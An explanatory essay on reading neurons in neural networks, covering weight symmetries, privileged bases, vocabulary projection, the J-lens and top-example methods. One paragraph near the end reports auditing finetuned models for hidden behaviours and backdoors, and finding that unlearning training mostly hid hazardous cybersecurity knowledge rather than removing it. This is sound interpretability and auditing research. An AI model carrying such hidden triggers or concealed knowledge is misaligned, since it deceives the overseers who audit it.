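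The size of the effect depends on the noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the best weights for a general version of the problem:

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

Here c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. If the noise is uncorrelated, the irrelevant input gets a weight of zero and the problem disappears. In the example with weights (1, 2), the correlation is −0.77 and the noise in x₁ is 2.6 times as large as the noise in x₂, which gives the ratio of 2.

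Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to run data through the classifier and calculate how each input varies together with the output. For a single neuron, this means replacing each weight with a covariance:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, z) / Var(z)

In the heartbeat example this gives (1, 0), which is right. They call the weights a filter and the covariances a pattern. The filter extracts the signal from the inputs, while the pattern describes how the signal appears in them. The two are proportional only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Calculating the pattern requires a sample of data, so this method loses the main convenience of reading weights.

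Whether x₂ is irrelevant depends on the question. Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and x₂ is not. They show that methods that remove an input or shuffle its values also make x₂ look important, and they treat this as a failing of those methods. But the classifier does depend on x₂, because without it the output would be s + d, which includes the heartbeat. The weight of −1 is therefore a correct part of a description of the neuron's arithmetic, though it is misleading to someone who wants to name what the neuron detects.

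The same problem arises with classifiers trained on the internal states of language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained linear probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe was in effect a single sigmoid neuron. It wasn't part of the model, but it read the residual stream and did the same arithmetic as the model's own neurons. It had to predict whether copying a state from the model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model answered directly would lead to the right answer. When Mehrafarin and Konstas then built directions for steering the models, they used the average states of the two classes rather than the probes' weights because, as Haufe and colleagues had pointed out, such weights also cancel noise and generally don't point along the difference between the classes.

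The choice between the filter and the pattern also seems to matter in practice. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares directions ranging from the filter to the pattern for specifying a concept to an image model. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the type of bird usually matches the background, results improved steadily as the direction got closer to the pattern.

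Gated neurons have the same problem in both of their weight vectors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two signals and one disturbance:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, with the disturbance removed. A SwiGLU neuron with gate weights (1, 0, −1) and up weights (0, 1, 1) computes roughly this function when the gate's pre-activation is large and positive. The third input has a nonzero weight in both vectors but carries no signal. Gradients are misleading too. At the input (2, 1, 0), the function's slopes are 1, 2 and 1, so x₃ looks as important as x₁. Gjølbye and colleagues' method fits a linear approximation around the input and then applies Haufe's correction. In this example it gives x₃ an importance of zero, and on synthetic images it marked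 fewer irrelevant pixels as important than the other methods they tried. It needs enough representative data near the input in question, which is hard to get when there are thousands of coordinates.

### Different weights, same function

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. The example neuron uses ReLU and adds its activation times (0.5, −2, 0) to the residual stream. We can multiply its incoming weights and bias by ten, to (20, 15, −10) and −10, and divide its outgoing vector by ten, to (0.05, −0.2, 0). On the input (1, 1, 0), its activation rises from 2.5 to 25, but it still adds (1.25, −5, 0). What it adds stays the same for every input, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c.

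*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that such rescaling fails for the sigmoid and tanh. Multiplying a sigmoid neuron's incoming weights by ten pushes it into saturation, and no change to the outgoing vector can undo that. But because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing vector leaves its contribution unchanged. Anyone who took positive weights as evidence for a concept and negative ones as evidence against it would reach opposite conclusions about two networks that compute the same function.

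The order of the neurons in a layer is also arbitrary with any nonlinearity, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of three tanh neurons has 3! = 6 orders and 2³ = 8 choices of sign, which gives 48 equivalent sets of weights. An MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, and the number of possible orders has more than 53,000 digits. So there is no reason to expect neuron 2760 of one model to resemble neuron 2760 of a model trained from a different random start.

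| Neuron | Change that leaves the function the same | What has no meaning on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Any of these | reorder the neurons in a layer | a neuron's number |
| ReLU | multiply incoming weights and bias by c > 0, divide the outgoing vector by c | the size of the incoming weights |
| tanh | reverse all signs | the sign of the incoming weights |
| Sigmoid | reverse all signs and adjust the next layer's bias | the sign of the incoming weights |
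| SwiGLU | multiply the up vector by any nonzero c, divide the outgoing vector by c | the size and sign of the up weights |

Rescaling does not change the ratios between the weights within a single vector. In every rescaled version of the example neuron, the first weight is 4/3 of the second. Researchers can compare the strength of two ReLU neurons by multiplying the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector by the length of its outgoing vector, since the factor c cancels in the product.

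Training can still favour some of the versions that these symmetries make equivalent. Many developers use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours versions with incoming and outgoing weights of similar size.

### Inputs without names

In the first layer of an image network, each incoming weight connects a neuron to a pixel. In later layers, each weight connects it to a neuron in an earlier layer, which researchers would have to interpret first.

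Transformers make this harder, because an MLP neuron's inputs are the coordinates of the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed that attention and MLP layers take their inputs from the stream through one matrix and add their results back through another. If someone rotated the stream and all of these matrices to match, the model would behave as before. For example, a quarter turn in the first two coordinates changes the example neuron's weights from (2, 1.5, −1) to (−1.5, 2, −1) and the input from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). The weighted sum is still 2 − 1 = 1, but the first weight is now −1.5 instead of 2, so a meaning assigned to the first coordinate before the rotation would no longer apply.

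Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to a whole transformer with 200 million parameters, after slightly modifying its normalisation step to treat all directions alike. The rotation raised the loss by less than the usual difference between two training runs.

Yet the coordinates of trained models were not arbitrary. In a typical layer of the researchers' standard model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values on test text. If the coordinates were arbitrary, large features should be spread thinly over all of them. The researchers also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for numbers that follow a bell curve and higher when a few extreme values dominate. It was far above 3 in the trained model and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

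They ruled out normalisation and rounding errors as causes and came to suspect Adam, a form of gradient descent. Adam sets the step size separately for each weight, so its updates depend on the axes along which the computer stores the weights. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the extreme coordinates in a model with 12 million parameters and concluded that Adam causes them. None of this shows that an extreme coordinate represents a concept.

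Researchers can read incoming weights in a way that doesn't depend on the coordinates. They multiply a neuron's incoming weights by the outgoing vector of an earlier component, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the results. Suppose a later neuron has incoming weights (1, 0.5, 3). Its connection to the example neuron, which has the outgoing vector (0.5, −2, 0), is 0.5 − 1 + 0 = −0.5. Each unit of the example neuron's activation lowers the later neuron's weighted sum by 0.5, apart from the effect of normalisation. Rotating the stream leaves this number unchanged. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call such numbers virtual weights. The normalisation step also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which researchers have to fold into the incoming weights before calculating anything.

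Virtual weights replace unlabeled coordinates with neurons that someone might be able to interpret, but there are many of them. If a 50-layer model has a stream of 4,096 coordinates and four times that many neurons in each layer, a neuron in the middle has about 400,000 virtual weights, roughly 100 for each stream coordinate. Many of the earlier neurons also fire together, so a large virtual weight may only cancel something else, as in the heartbeat example.

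### Which axes are special

The rotation argument applies to any purely linear part of a network. Two linear layers compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ changes every number between the layers but not the output, because M⁻¹ and M cancel. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give an example with three concepts:

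| Concept | Original coordinates | After the change of basis |
|---|---|---|
| noun | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, −3, 2) |
| singular | (0, 1, 0) | (1.5, 7, 4) |
| animal | (0, 0, 1) | (6, −2.5, 1) |

Each position has one meaning in the original coordinates. A system that uses the new coordinates behaves identically, but all three concepts contribute to every position. For example, a singular noun for an animal is (8, 1.5, 7) in the new coordinates.

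A nonlinearity applied to each neuron separately rules out most such changes. To leave the network's function unchanged, M would have to satisfy φ(Mz) = Mφ(z) for every z. Suppose two ReLU neurons have weighted sums (1, −1), so their activations are (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU does not change. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed the function.

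For ReLU, the only changes that pass this test are reordering and positive rescaling, and for tanh they are reordering and sign flips. These are the symmetries listed above, and they all map each neuron axis onto a neuron axis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a set of axes that the architecture singles out a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. The architecture singles out the neuron axes in this way only if the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes networks whose nonlinearity rescales a layer's whole vector according to its length, and any rotation of that vector is still a symmetry.

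A privileged basis favors features that line up with neurons. If French has its own neuron, the neuron's threshold can filter out weak evidence of French without affecting other features, whereas if French shares its neurons with other features, the threshold applies to the mixture. But alignment isn't guaranteed, and *Toy Models of Superposition* describes superposition as a pressure in the other direction. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether neurons are interpretable, but answering that requires experiments, such as comparing neurons with random directions.

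Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that Llama 3.1 8B needs to make verbs agree with their subjects, holding all other components at their average values. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the components were neuron activations than when they were coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which is a linear mixture of the same activations. They hypothesize that this is because only the activations have a privileged basis, which fits the result well.

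Solinsky and Pakhomov are more dismissive. They call the assumption that positions in a model's internal vectors mean something unwarranted, and they attribute polysemantic neurons to how easily one basis can replace another. This argument is good for the residual stream but much weaker for MLP neurons, because their example requires a system without nonlinearities. They acknowledge this and accept that activation functions somewhat concentrate meaning in individual neurons.

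### Early attempts to read hidden units

Researchers ran into most of these problems in the 1980s, in networks small enough to print on a page. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of distributed representation to work by Hinton and others in 1986. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

Hinton's network from that year learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. Given a person and a relation such as "has aunt", it had to name the right relative. Each person had their own input, which fed into a layer of six units. Hinton plotted the weights into those six units and found that one separated the English family from the Italian one, another tracked generation, and another tracked the branch of the family, though the input encoded none of these properties.

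Reading the weights worked here because exactly one person was active at a time. The weighted sum was that person's weight plus the bias, so a unit's 24 weights were a complete table of its responses. Unlike a neuron in a language model, the unit also had named inputs and no second active input whose noise a weight might cancel.

Smolensky, also in 1986, treated neurons and concepts as two coordinate systems for the same activity. In a linear network, a description in terms of concepts can be as good as one in terms of neurons, and the laws have the same form in both, but nonlinearities break this equivalence. Arora and colleagues cite Smolensky for the view that concepts need not line up with neurons. They accept this as a general possibility, even though their results favour neurons.

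Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, studied a larger network called NETtalk. It received seven letters of text at a time and had to produce the sound of the middle one, using 80 hidden units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound and grouped similar patterns together, rather than trying to name the units from their weights. Vowels and consonants separated completely. The vowel groups mostly followed the letter, while the consonant groups depended more on the sound. Networks trained from different random starts had completely different weights but nearly the same groups. The analysis showed how the layer as a whole organised the task but did not describe any single unit.

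Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, turned weights into rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true". Their method groups a unit's weights by size, replaces each weight with its group's average and drops groups too small to affect whether the unit fires. It then readjusts the biases and writes out what remains as rules. For example, a unit with weights (2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 0.1) and bias −3 becomes "at least two of the first three inputs are on". Expressing this with rules that only join conditions with "and" would take three rules, and expressing "at least five of ten" would take 252.

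The example neuron also has a rule of this kind. If we treat its three weights as equal in size, it fires when at least two of these are true: the first input is on, the second is on, the third is off. For inputs of 0 or 1, this rule is equivalent to the earlier one, "x₁ + x₂ is greater than x₃", and has the same limits.

On two problems in DNA analysis, Towell and Shavlik's rules were readable and nearly as accurate as the networks they summarised. But the researchers had built those networks from rules that biologists already used, so every hidden unit representing one of those rules had a name before training began. Their method assumed that training left these meanings largely intact and that units were nearly always fully on or fully off. By contrast, a neuron in a language model starts with random weights, has graded inputs without names and usually has thousands of nonzero weights,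 although some researchers now train models in which most weights are zero.

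## Reading what a neuron adds to the rest of the network

A language-model neuron reads its inputs from coordinates that have no labels, but its outgoing vector eventually affects which words the model predicts. This vector is the same whatever makes the neuron fire, so a researcher can examine which next words it makes more likely without knowing what triggers the neuron or running any text through the model.

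### From an outgoing vector to a list of words

At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix holds one vector per token. The model multiplies the stream by a token's vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products to get that token's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum of contributions, a researcher can do the same calculation with a single neuron's outgoing vector, leaving normalisation aside.

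The example neuron has the outgoing vector (0.5, −2, 0). With an invented vocabulary of four tokens, it has these effects on the logits:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Effect per unit of activation | At activation 2.5 | At activation −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | (1, −1, 0) | 2.5 | 6.25 | −2.5 |
| ship | (1, −0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 3.75 | −1.5 |
| the | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tax | (0, 1, 1) | −2 | −5 | 2 |

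Each unit of activation raises the logit of "boat" by 2.5, which multiplies its odds against "the" by e^2.5, or about 12. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In a real model, researchers sort the whole vocabulary by these effects and read both ends of the list, a method called vocabulary projection. Stronger firing makes the effects larger but doesn't change their order, so one list is enough for each neuron. When the activation is positive, the neuron promotes the tokens at the top and suppresses those at the bottom; when it is negative, the neuron does the reverse, as in the last column. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron needs a description for each end of the list.

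### MLP layers as key-value memories

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compared such lists with the texts that made the neurons fire. They called a neuron's incoming weights its key and its outgoing vector its value. They proposed that the key matches a pattern in the text so far, and the value promotes words likely to follow that pattern.

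Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, graduate students looked at the 25 training texts with the highest activations and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. A neuron's patterns were sometimes related. For one neuron, the students listed "ends with the word 'press'" and "press/news related" as separate patterns.

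The evidence about values is weaker. For every neuron, the researchers took the training text with the highest activation and checked whether its next token was also the top token on the neuron's list. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the lists did contain real information, although most neurons failed the test. The test is strict, because a neuron that promotes "ship" fails if the next word is "boat". Some neurons did very well. One in layer 15 had "part" at the top of its list, and "part" was the next word in 92% of its 50 top texts, for example after "owing in large".

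A neuron's list also doesn't show what the whole layer predicts. On a typical text, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons fired, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any neuron in it. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to "boat" and 2.5 to "ship", while another adds 3 to "train" and 2.5 to "ship". Together they add 5 to "ship" and only 3 to each of the other words, although "ship" is not at the top of either neuron's list.

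*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one way to understand the MLP layer. But Geva and colleagues' numbers are more consistent with a layer that combines many small adjustments than with one that looks up a single stored answer.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons have an important effect that their token lists don't show. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small whose outgoing vectors are unusually long but barely change any token's score relative to the others. Training penalised large weights, so the researchers suspected the vectors were long because they had some other use.

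They traced that use to the normalisation step before the unembedding, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. A simplified version of this step divides the stream by its length. Suppose there are two tokens, with unembedding vectors (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0). The stream (4, 3, 0) has length 5, so it becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0). The logits are then 8 and 6, and the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

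If a neuron adds (0, 0, 12), every entry on its list is zero, because neither token uses the third coordinate. But the stream's length increases to 13, which shrinks the logits to 3.1 and 2.3 and changes the probabilities to 68% and 32%. The first token is still more likely, but by a smaller margin.

GPT-2 Small has about a dozen directions in its residual stream that hardly affect any logit, and these neurons add almost exclusively to those directions. Researchers call the neurons entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues held each neuron at its average activation, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its scale fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference to the effect on the loss for 100 randomly selected neurons, but it made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons.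 They also found entropy neurons in other model families, including LLaMA2 7B.

One of them, neuron 2378 in layer 11, seems to make the model hedge. When the researchers gave GPT-2 the same 100 tokens twice in a row, the model became much more confident the second time. Preventing this neuron from rising above its average activation on the first copy cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Hedging slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but avoids a large loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong.

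A list can also suggest the wrong function. Stolfo and colleagues identified "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. One of these, neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M, promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This pushes the model towards ordinary word frequencies, because the model on average overpredicts common tokens. The neuron's list alone might suggest the opposite effect, so interpreting it requires knowing what the model would have predicted without the neuron.

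### Kurtosis and ROTATE

Many lists have no clear theme or known function. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to split such lists into readable parts. Their method, ROTATE, uses only the weights to search for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that strongly affect a few tokens and barely affect most others.

They measure this with kurtosis, which takes each token's distance from the average effect in standard deviations, raises it to the fourth power and averages the results:

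Kurt(z) = average of ((zᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴

Here zᵢ is the effect on token i, μ is the average effect and σ is the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a vector promotes one token out of 100 and doesn't affect the others, the kurtosis is 98. If it promotes ten of them equally, the kurtosis is about 8.

Kurtosis doesn't measure whether the promoted tokens are related. A vector that promotes "dog" and "puppy" has the same kurtosis as one that promotes "dog" and "tax". In practice, though, neurons that promote related tokens do seem to have higher kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that an earlier study had identified as promoting a single concept and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

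ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector w and searches for a vector v = Rw that minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

U is the unembedding matrix, so vU is the list of effects for v. The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalises moving away from w, and λ sets the balance. R is strictly a reflection, not a rotation, and can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so only the penalty keeps v related to the neuron. After each search, the method masks the tokens that contributed most and starts again, to avoid finding the same direction twice. Fifty rounds give fifty directions, which Avrahamy and colleagues call vocabulary channels.

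To test channels in a neuron's outgoing vector, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it a prompt that asks for repetition and inserted the vector where the next item should be. When they removed a channel from the vector before inserting it, that channel's top tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often in the answers. Removing a different channel of the same neuron made those tokens appear 14% to 24% more often. The channels therefore carry separable information. However, the test shows what the model can decode from a vector in isolation, which may differ from what the neuron contributes in ordinary text.

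The researchers also split the gate vectors and asked another model to write texts matching each channel's description. For 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the model and layer, these texts made the neuron fire more than unrelated texts did. The highest rate was 49% for directions from sparse autoencoders and 25% for random directions. ROTATE exceeded chance by the most in middle and late layers.

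Channels mean different things in a neuron's gate vector and in its outgoing vector. Different inputs can match different channels of the gate vector, but whenever the neuron fires, it adds all of the outgoing vector's channels at once, always in the same proportions.

### Allowing for later layers with the J-lens

Vocabulary projection treats a vector from layer 5 as if it went straight to the unembedding, though every later layer can respond to it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which accounts for these responses on average. They developed it to read out, at an intermediate layer, concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

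Elie's *J-space, open models* describes the calculation as nudging the residual stream at one layer and recording how the final layer changes. Doing this for each coordinate gives a table of slopes called a Jacobian. Averaging the tables over many positions and texts gives one matrix J for the layer. To read a neuron with outgoing vector w, a researcher multiplies w by J and then applies the unembedding matrix as before.

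Suppose that, on average, later layers swap the first two coordinates of the stream. The example neuron's vector (0.5, −2, 0) then reaches the end as (−2, 0.5, 0). Its effect on "boat" changes from 2.5 to −2.5 and its effect on "tax" from −2 to 0.5, which puts "tax" at the top of the list.

Because the J-lens averages over contexts, it gives zero for a nudge that raises a logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that some positions produce very noisy slopes, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and learns a weight for each. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the J++ lens more reliably found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

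### Three objections to reading neurons

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to reexamine three reasons researchers had given up on neurons. They describe this work in the first of two posts they published on 23 November 2026 as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program.

The first objection is that a single neuron fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the rest of the network rather than what makes them fire, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is compatible with a neuron firing on unrelated texts, and even having different meanings for positive and negative activations, as long as it adds one concept each time it fires.

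One example is the "John" neuron, which promotes the name "John" on two unrelated prompts. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so a token list calculated from its outgoing vector would place "John" among the suppressed tokens.

The 1% figure doesn't necessarily conflict with ROTATE, which splits outgoing vectors in the same Llama model into dozens of channels. ROTATE runs fifty rounds on every vector, so the number of channels is a poor guide to the number of concepts. Several channels may belong to one concept, and others may be too weak to matter. The two projects also read the vectors differently, since ROTATE applies the unembedding directly. The 1% figure also depends on what counts as unrelated, and a stricter standard would change it.

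The second objection is that models represent concepts differently from layer to layer, so the outputs of neurons in different layers can't be read the same way. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. The near-zero agreement rate that Geva and colleagues found in lower layers is poor evidence against a shared space. They had suggested that those layers might use a different space, but the rate would also be close to zero if early neurons weren't predicting the next word.

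The third objection is that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap largely agree, since they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher may be able to read how the model recalls a fact even when editing one neuron wouldn't remove that fact.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

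If these readings are right, they should help researchers choose neurons. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap had either an AI agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons using each neuron's top-firing texts, automatic description and J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

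The researchers also used the outgoing vectors for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. This worked about as well as trained methods. Detection depends on what triggers a neuron and steering on its effects, so the two tests support different claims about a neuron. Both tests used neurons selected for the purpose, so the good results don't show that a typical neuron is equally readable.

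Comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Effects that depend on the context

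No fixed list can capture an effect that depends on what else is in the text. Take the later neuron from before, whose virtual weight from the example neuron is −0.5, and suppose that it uses ReLU. When the example neuron has an activation of 2.5, it lowers the later neuron's weighted sum by 1.25. The result depends on what that sum would otherwise have been:

| Later neuron's sum without the example neuron | Its activation without | Its activation with | Change |
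|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, the example neuron switches the later neuron off, removing everything the later neuron would have added. In the third, the example neuron has no effect on the later one. Vocabulary projection leaves out all three cases, while the J-lens averages the slopes over many such contexts.

Attention complicates this further because it can copy a neuron's output to later positions in the text. A neuron that marks an open quotation may have little effect on the next word and its largest effect on a word twenty tokens later. Tigges and colleagues therefore trace which later neurons use a neuron's output when it fires, and group its firings by their role in the computation. Unlike a vocabulary list, this requires running the model on text.

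## Finding the inputs that make a neuron fire

A neuron's weights determine its response to every possible input, but they don't show which inputs occur in practice. To learn what makes a neuron fire, researchers run the network and look for inputs that activate the neuron strongly. They can collect the examples with the highest activations, match activations to labelled concepts, or synthesise an input from scratch. They can also start from a concept and search for the few neurons that predict it.

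### Collecting top examples

The most common method is to run the network on a large dataset, record the neuron's activation on every input, and read the ten or twenty inputs that activate it most. For a language model, the inputs are tokens, which researchers read with the surrounding text.

Listing the passages that most strongly activate a neuron involves several choices besides the dataset. If the list can include a passage more than once, one repetitive document may fill it. Researchers can rank passages by their highest activation, which favours neurons that respond to single words, or by their average activation, which favours neurons that respond to something present throughout, such as the language. Ranking from high to low leaves out the passages that produce a gated neuron's most negative activations.

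People typically go wrong by assuming that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly resemble the others that activate it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the smallest Pythia language model that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". Yet when the researchers ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who read only those 20 would have missed nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

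A coherent list of top images also doesn't prove that the neuron is a special unit. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected top images for single neurons in AlexNet and in a handwritten-digit classifier, then for random directions, ranking images by a random weighted combination of a layer's activations. Both kinds of list looked coherent. In the digit network, one neuron's top images shared a diagonal straight stroke, and one random direction's top images shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single neurons were no more meaningful than random directions, and that the information was in the layer's activations as a whole.

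The researchers judged the lists of top images by eye, without scoring them or counting failures. They also acknowledged that these images don't explain how a network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score computed over a whole dataset. They studied image networks in which each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, producing a map of activations. Their dataset, Broden, has labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, in most cases pixel by pixel.

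For each neuron, the method finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above the threshold. It then compares the marked pixels with the pixels that carry a given label, using the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

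Suppose a neuron fires on 500 pixels, the label "dog" covers 1,000, and 200 pixels are in both groups. The intersection over union (IoU) is 200 / (500 + 1,000 − 200), or about 0.15. The score drops when the neuron fires on pixels that aren't part of a dog and when it fails to fire on pixels that are.

Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its IoU was above 0.04, which is a lenient cut-off. In the dog example, an overlap of 58 pixels would be enough, even though 88% of the marked pixels would not be part of a dog. They report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how networks compared with each other. When a neuron passed the cut-off for several concepts, they kept only the best match, so "dog detector" in their results doesn't mean that the neuron detects only dogs.

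The method can find only concepts that someone has labelled. The researchers showed people the top image patches for neurons that had a recognisable meaning and asked whether the automatic label fitted. People accepted the label for 71% of these neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where Broden had too few labels for simple colours and textures. They accepted labels written by humans more often, for 91% of the neurons in the last layer and 82% in the first.

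To test Szegedy and colleagues' claim, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of the 256 neurons in that last convolutional layer, so that each new axis mixed all the neurons. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it and classify images exactly as before. The match with labelled concepts therefore depended on the neuron axes, not just on what the layer as a whole represented.

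The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the activation range, and a direction can have coherent top images and still be a poor detector. For example, in a set of photographs that each contain either a dog or a wheel, a dog neuron might reach an activation of 10 on the clearest dogs, and a wheel neuron 8 on the clearest wheels. The sum of the two neurons is a direction whose top ten images would all be dogs, so by eye it would look like a dog detector. Further down the ranking, dogs and wheels would be mixed, and the direction's IoU with "dog" would be lower than the dog neuron's.

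Single neurons and rotated directions probably differ in more than their scores. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer 2017 version of the work, reports that for most concepts, the top patches for single neurons also looked better than those for the best rotated directions. However, the experiment would have counted a rotated direction as a failure if it tracked something without a label in Broden. The rotation experiment is still the better evidence on whether neurons are special, because it compares them with mixtures of the same activations under a fixed rule. In language models, Arora and colleagues similarly found that a computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to find such directions.

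### Synthesising an input

Instead of searching a dataset, researchers can construct an input that makes the neuron fire strongly, a method called activation maximisation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal as

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − R(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on the input x, and argmax means the input that makes the expression in brackets largest. R is the regulariser, a penalty on inputs that don't look natural. The procedure usually starts from a random image, calculates how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and adjusts all the pixels a little to raise a − R. It repeats this many times, as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

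For the example neuron, with weights (2, 1.5, −1) and bias −1, the slopes are the weights. Without a penalty, the search would keep increasing the input in that direction forever. If the penalty R is half the squared length of the input, the search stops at (2, 1.5, −1), where the activation is 6.25. This is the same template that the incoming weights gave. The neuron never receives this input if its inputs are always 0 or 1.

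The starting point also matters. At (0, 0, 0) the example neuron's weighted sum is −1, so the slope of the ReLU is zero and the search can't begin. Maximising the weighted sum instead of the activation avoids this. Text is also a problem, because a small step from the vector for "dog" gives a vector that doesn't represent any token.

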